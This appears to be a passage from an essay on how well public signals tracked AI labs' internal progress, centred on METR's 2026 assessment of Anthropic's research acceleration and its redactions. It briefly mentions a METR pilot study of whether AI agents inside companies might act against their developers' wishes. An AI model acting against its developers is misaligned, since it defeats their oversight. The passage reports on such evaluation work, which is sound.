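Labs occasionally correct such guesses. In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch's estimate of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for that model agrees with the correction but may be based on it.

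### Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's R1

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. A week earlier DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had said the final training run for R1's underlying model used only about $5.6 million of computing.

Many investors concluded that labs would need fewer chips. Two days before the fall, Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, had made a version of this argument in *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock* (2025). He also pointed to other threats, such as large customers designing their own chips.

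Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the financial year that ended the day before the fall, and about $216 billion in the next. In spring 2026 Todd reported that the price of renting AI computing power had risen by 30% in four months, after historically dropping by about 30% a year. Greenblatt put the AI industry's expected capital spending for 2026 at around $650 billion.

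The pessimists had underestimated how much demand for computing would grow once the same amount of computing could do more. A lab that learns to train models more cheaply can use the same chips to train a better one. Reasoning models like R1 also use a lot of computing for each answer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument at the time, citing the economist William Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. The argument was sound, though Nadella had an interest in defending Microsoft's spending on data centres. The $5.6 million figure also excluded the cost of DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

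Nvidia's later growth doesn't prove that the investors were foolish. If they thought there was a one-in-three chance that cheap training would halve the company's value, a fall of 17% was about right, and the more likely outcome then happened. The timing is harder to defend, because DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December. Nvidia's fall mostly reflected how investors interpreted public information, whereas Alchian could hope that lithium share prices reflected secret information.

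### Sora and advertising

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, in September 2025. The next month Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End?* (2025) that the app showed OpenAI had lowered its ambitions. He reasoned that a company expecting its technology to run large parts of the economy soon would not try to make quick money from advertising alongside fake videos. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, but OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, which seemed to fit Newport's argument.

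Newport had a point about priorities. Chips that are making videos can't train models at the same time, and engineers who are building an app could be working on something else. OpenAI seems to have decided Sora wasn't worth the resources, since it announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

But a lab that expects powerful AI still has to pay its bills until the AI arrives. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Suppose a lab has $60 billion in the bank, spends $30 billion a year and expects powerful AI in three years. Without revenue, it runs out of money after two. Advertising that brings in $10 billion a year would fund the third. Altman made a similar argument when people criticised Sora, saying that OpenAI needed capital and that almost all of its research effort still went into AGI. He would probably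 have said this whether or not it was true, but the reported figures support his claim that OpenAI needed capital.

The lab's leaders may also be unsure when powerful AI will arrive, and successful products make it easier to raise money if it takes longer than they hope. Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, yet it also sells as much as it can and, as Tully reports, raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026. A lab can therefore want revenue now and still expect powerful AI.

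Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI's leaders expect powerful AI within three years. If there is a 60% chance that they would sell advertising with that expectation and an 80% chance without it, seeing the advertisements should lower the observer's estimate only to 33%. Newport's conclusion requires the 60% figure to be close to zero.

In 2026, less than a year after Newport's essay, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Anyone who took Sora as a sign that AI was stalling was wrong, though these results are weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2025. AI's effect on the economy has been slower to appear. In April 2026 Greenblatt guessed that AI accounted for only about 0.5% of American GDP, excluding investment.

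### Revenue growth

Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Todd reasons that companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more out of it. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Much of this apparent acceleration may come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If the rates were exactly 3.5 and 10, their combined revenue would grow 4.8-fold in a year when OpenAI started with 80% of it, and 6.75-fold when each started with half, even though neither company was growing faster.

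Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic could keep growing as fast once it had caught up with OpenAI. Growth slowed in the third quarter, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, and four quarters of such growth would multiply it by about 4.6. One quarter isn't much evidence of a lasting slowdown. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had gone through a weak period compared with its rivals' and expected growth to pick up again.

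Revenue also lags behind capability. Customers take months to test a tool and change how they work, chip shortages limit how much a lab can sell, and a model that only staff can use brings in no sales. Anthropic's slow quarter, for example, ended seven weeks before it released the Riemann proof.

Revenue can also overstate how useful AI is, because companies often pay for a tool before they know whether it works. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consultancy Bain found that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". According to Tully, the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in its October 2026 filing, but some of them may still be experimenting. Contract renewal rates would be better evidence of usefulness.

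Sales below cost are weaker evidence of usefulness, since customers may buy only because the price is low. In late 2025 Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars, so subsidized prices are a much less plausible explanation for its recent growth.

Frontier labs' revenue growth will probably slow eventually even if models keep improving. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes the natural expectation that their revenue will go from tripling each year to doubling, and then to growing by 50% or less, as they approach the size of the world's largest companies. A slowdown would be better evidence that AI itself had stalled if chip rental prices also fell sharply, because labs that were only short of computing power would still be bidding for more.

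## How well did outside estimates match inside data?

Outsiders who rely on indirect evidence such as revenue, chips and job advertisements seldom learn how accurate their estimates were. They had an unusual chance to check in November 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on data from inside the company. Several outsiders had already made their own estimates.

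### How far behind are outsiders?

For a few well-known models, enough has come out to estimate how long the lab had them before everyone else did:

| Model | Earliest known point inside the lab | Until the public knew what it could do | Until the public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| o1 | Q*, by November 2023 | About 10 months | About 10 months |
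| OpenAI's olympiad model | The competition, July 2025 | Days | Months |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | 6 weeks | No general release, but a successor after 15 weeks |

An average of these figures would mean little, because they are measured from different starting points. A model that has just finished pre-training still needs months of further training and testing. Q* in November 2023 was an early project that could do some school mathematics, so OpenAI did not yet have anything as good as o1 at the start of those ten months. These are also famous cases, and labs release most models sooner. The table does suggest that labs now announce impressive results quickly, even when they don't release the model.

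Buck Shlegeris and Anders measured the labs' lead differently. Shlegeris imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn some months later, based on which would help him more in making AI go well. He guessed that the job is worth about 2.5 months of foresight.

He reached this conclusion by considering three kinds of inside knowledge. He thought the most important was how labs train models to behave well and prevent misuse, because outsiders learn little about it. He ranked early knowledge of what new models can do second. He put technical tricks last, since outsiders can learn many of them from openly published models and most don't matter for safety. There were exceptions, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Staff at OpenAI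 and Anthropic knew these before Google DeepMind published them.

The 2.5-month figure is Shlegeris's personal judgement. He says it is similar to the median view of the lab staff he asked, but he would like someone to do a proper survey. He also talks to lab researchers all the time, so the figure would presumably be higher for someone who only reads the news. Employees don't know everything either. They mostly learn about their own company, and ChatGPT's popularity surprised even the people who built it.

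Shlegeris expected competition to shrink the lead at first, because a lab in a close race is under pressure to release good models quickly. But if AI speeds up one lab's research until it is clearly ahead of its rivals, that lab can keep its best models for internal use. Labs may also sell more finished products, which reveal less about the models underneath. The same delay also matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, a 2.5-month delay covers as much progress as a five-month delay used to.

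A growing delay between finishing models and releasing them also makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose a lab's best model improves by 20 points in a year. If the lab always releases its models one month after finishing them, outsiders see the same rate. If the delay grows from one month to four over that year, outsiders see the 20 points spread over 15 months, or 16 points a year. If the lab stopped releasing its best models, outsiders could miss an acceleration completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions one such model, "Model 2", which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 and had no plans to release.

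### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models.

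METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's capability score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. It dated unreleased models by when most employees got access, so that growing release delays would not distort the comparison. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

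That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. METR also had to make assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. For example, if its score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6, the ratio would be only 1.4. METR also suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

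METR's overall conclusion also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Press reports left out some of these details. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by stating that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the type of task.

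METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would have made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the true acceleration was only 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

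### What outsiders already knew

Two days after METR started work, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report's public message was that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had also read the private version, which was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

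The public wording may have been accurate, but it gave outsiders the wrong impression. Someone who knew only that the speed-up was significant and below 2x might have guessed 1.5x. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at a doubling of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

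A careful reader could have noticed some of Anthropic's doubt without seeing the private version. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post published the day after the report, observed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low "but with noticeably less conviction". One reason was that models had reached the top of the company's best tests, so those tests could no longer measure how much better the next model was.

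Anthropic then published more specific figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before his article, and that the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The various estimates were:

| Estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
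| Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Significant, but below 2 |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for the Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
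| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |

The August report was about how much AI had sped up research, while METR's index measured how much faster the models were improving for any reason. A lab could have one without the other, for instance if faster research went into harder problems.

Greenblatt's forecast looks too low, but the data don't rule it out. METR's central figures imply that AI alone made progress about 1.6 times as fast, well above his range. With the 1.4 estimate, AI's contribution comes to about 1.3, the top of his range. The people who had only read the latest system cards came closer to METR's central estimate.

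### Which public signals pointed the right way?

The system cards did best, which fits Redwood Research's earlier advice to trust precise claims that other people check. Public models were less helpful. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at those could argue that the pace had stayed the same except for one jump at Mythos. One jump and a lasting acceleration look alike until several more models arrive. METR's scores for newer internal models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

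Other public data did show an acceleration, but probably an earlier one. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The reasoning model o1 came out in September 2024, so much of that change falls within METR's baseline period. An observer could therefore be right that AI progress had accelerated without knowing whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026.

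The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output also indicated the right direction, but it was hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, used figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* to argue that AI had plausibly more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though he noted that others at METR disagreed.

An eightfold rise in code output could be evidence that AI has sped up more than the writing of code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half planning and checking it. If AI made the writing instant but each piece of code still needed as much planning and checking, they could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has also sped up the planning and checking, or that much of the new code needs little thought and may be worth little. The code count doesn't show which is true.

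Researchers could also be far more productive without the models improving much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how large a gain in productivity it would take to double progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not on the Anthropic project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. The reasoning is roughly:

1. Models improve because labs use more compute and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. Suppose each used to account for half of progress.
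2. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers' discoveries have to come three times as fast to double overall progress, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
3. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If their work and the compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work. Tripling the pace therefore takes nine times as much work.
4. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more.

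Cotra's range for the third step was 4 to 9, and the fourth step brought the estimate to about 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra found the match striking, but it is weak evidence. The staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose. Different assumptions in the first three steps would also have given quite different estimates.

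The same arithmetic shows how someone could have forecast a small acceleration. If AI had only doubled researchers' output, discoveries would come about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast, which is within Greenblatt's range. If AI had multiplied their output by 12, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. The forecast therefore depended heavily on whether the forecaster believed staff who said AI had made them many times faster.

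There was good reason to doubt developers' own reports of how much AI sped them up. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models seemed to speed developers up, but that its method of testing this had become unreliable.

Outside evidence sometimes corrected a lab's argument. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the evidence presented didn't support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) still agreed with the conclusion in May, partly because its own tests supported it and because nobody had publicly reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had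 automated research in any important field. Many people had been using the model for months by then, so the lack of such reports was informative. Outsiders had no equivalent evidence about internal models in the autumn.

Cotra's record shows how hard it was to forecast even public models. In January 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 5 hours, succeeding about half the time. On 14 January, Cotra forecast how long those tasks would be by the end of the year, with a middle estimate of 24 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that this forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But the confidence interval for that figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, and 12 hours in March would be compatible with 24 in December if progress slowed. The new figure showed most clearly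 that the tests were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely.

### Were the labs' warnings discounted too much?

Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's result than by how much it surprised other people. People with inside information had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up, and he thought outsiders should have assumed that this was a normal reaction to what those people knew. In his view, anyone who changed their mind a lot after METR's report had made a mistake earlier. He says this includes METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration.

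Some of the warnings were also easy to check. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that AI research was on its way to full automation. He did not expect this to happen in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model might train its own successor from start to finish, at least as a demonstration with a weaker model. He said his view came primarily from public information, such as published papers, so readers could assess most of his argument without trusting Anthropic.

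The case for caution is that a lab has reasons to say its progress is accelerating whether or not it is, since investors like to hear it. Amodei's forecast about code had also been wrong about the date. Suppose an observer thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. If the company's leaders would give warnings like these with probability 0.9 if progress had doubled and 0.6 if it hadn't, hearing them should raise the estimate to 39%. METR's report was much stronger evidence. If METR would report a doubling with probability 0.7 if it was real and 0.15 if it wasn't, the report should raise the estimate from 39% to 75%.

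An observer can therefore give the warnings reasonable weight and still change their mind a lot when METR reports. Mowshowitz is right only about people who gave the warnings too little weight, and a large change of mind isn't enough to identify them.

His criticism is stronger when applied to the system cards, where exaggeration is riskier for a lab. People who still expected a speed-up of about 1.2 in October had either ignored fairly good evidence or had a specific reason to distrust Anthropic's index. On balance, outsiders seem to have discounted the labs' claims too much. But one case doesn't establish how much to discount them in future, particularly since METR's evidence came from the same company.

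### What evaluators add, and what readers take on trust

METR's headline figure was only slightly above the one in the latest system card. The card's larger contribution was information about what caused the acceleration. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre, but they don't know how a lab divides its chips, so they couldn't have ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. They also had little basis for estimating how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

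Unfortunately, readers can check those conclusions least. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra points out that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are among the missing parts, as is the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

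Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since METR's list of what it couldn't describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts, which could help rivals learn which methods were working. The redactions are therefore only weak evidence that the hidden material was more alarming than the published conclusions.

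The redactions were also a change from earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Evidence about how to make research faster is probably more valuable to a competitor than evidence about misbehaving agents, so the difference may be due more to the subject than to any general increase in secrecy.

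Readers have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's record gives readers some reason to trust it. It had publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and if Mowshowitz is right about what its team expected, it wasn't seeking this result. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect how much it gets in future.

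Readers also have to trust the data that Anthropic supplied. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been mundane, such as lack of time, but outsiders still don't know how the compute was divided.

The terms for evaluators have improved in some ways. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can no longer veto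 what METR publishes. It can still redact non-public information, but METR can say when this has happened and whether its findings depended on what was removed.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An agreed scope can give assessors less access than an employee has, although Anthropic's right to decline requests also limits access.

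Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a problem with relying on evaluators at this stage. Auditors normally check specific claims against settled standards, but companies don't yet make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no agreed way to measure it. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers can't help develop those standards. Even METR's team, which had seen the evidence, didn't fully agree on how fast Anthropic was moving.

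Delays in publication could matter as much as redactions. Shlegeris guessed that inside knowledge gives about 2.5 months of foresight. If that is right, a finding that a lab held back for two months would reach outsiders shortly before they would have learned much of it anyway.
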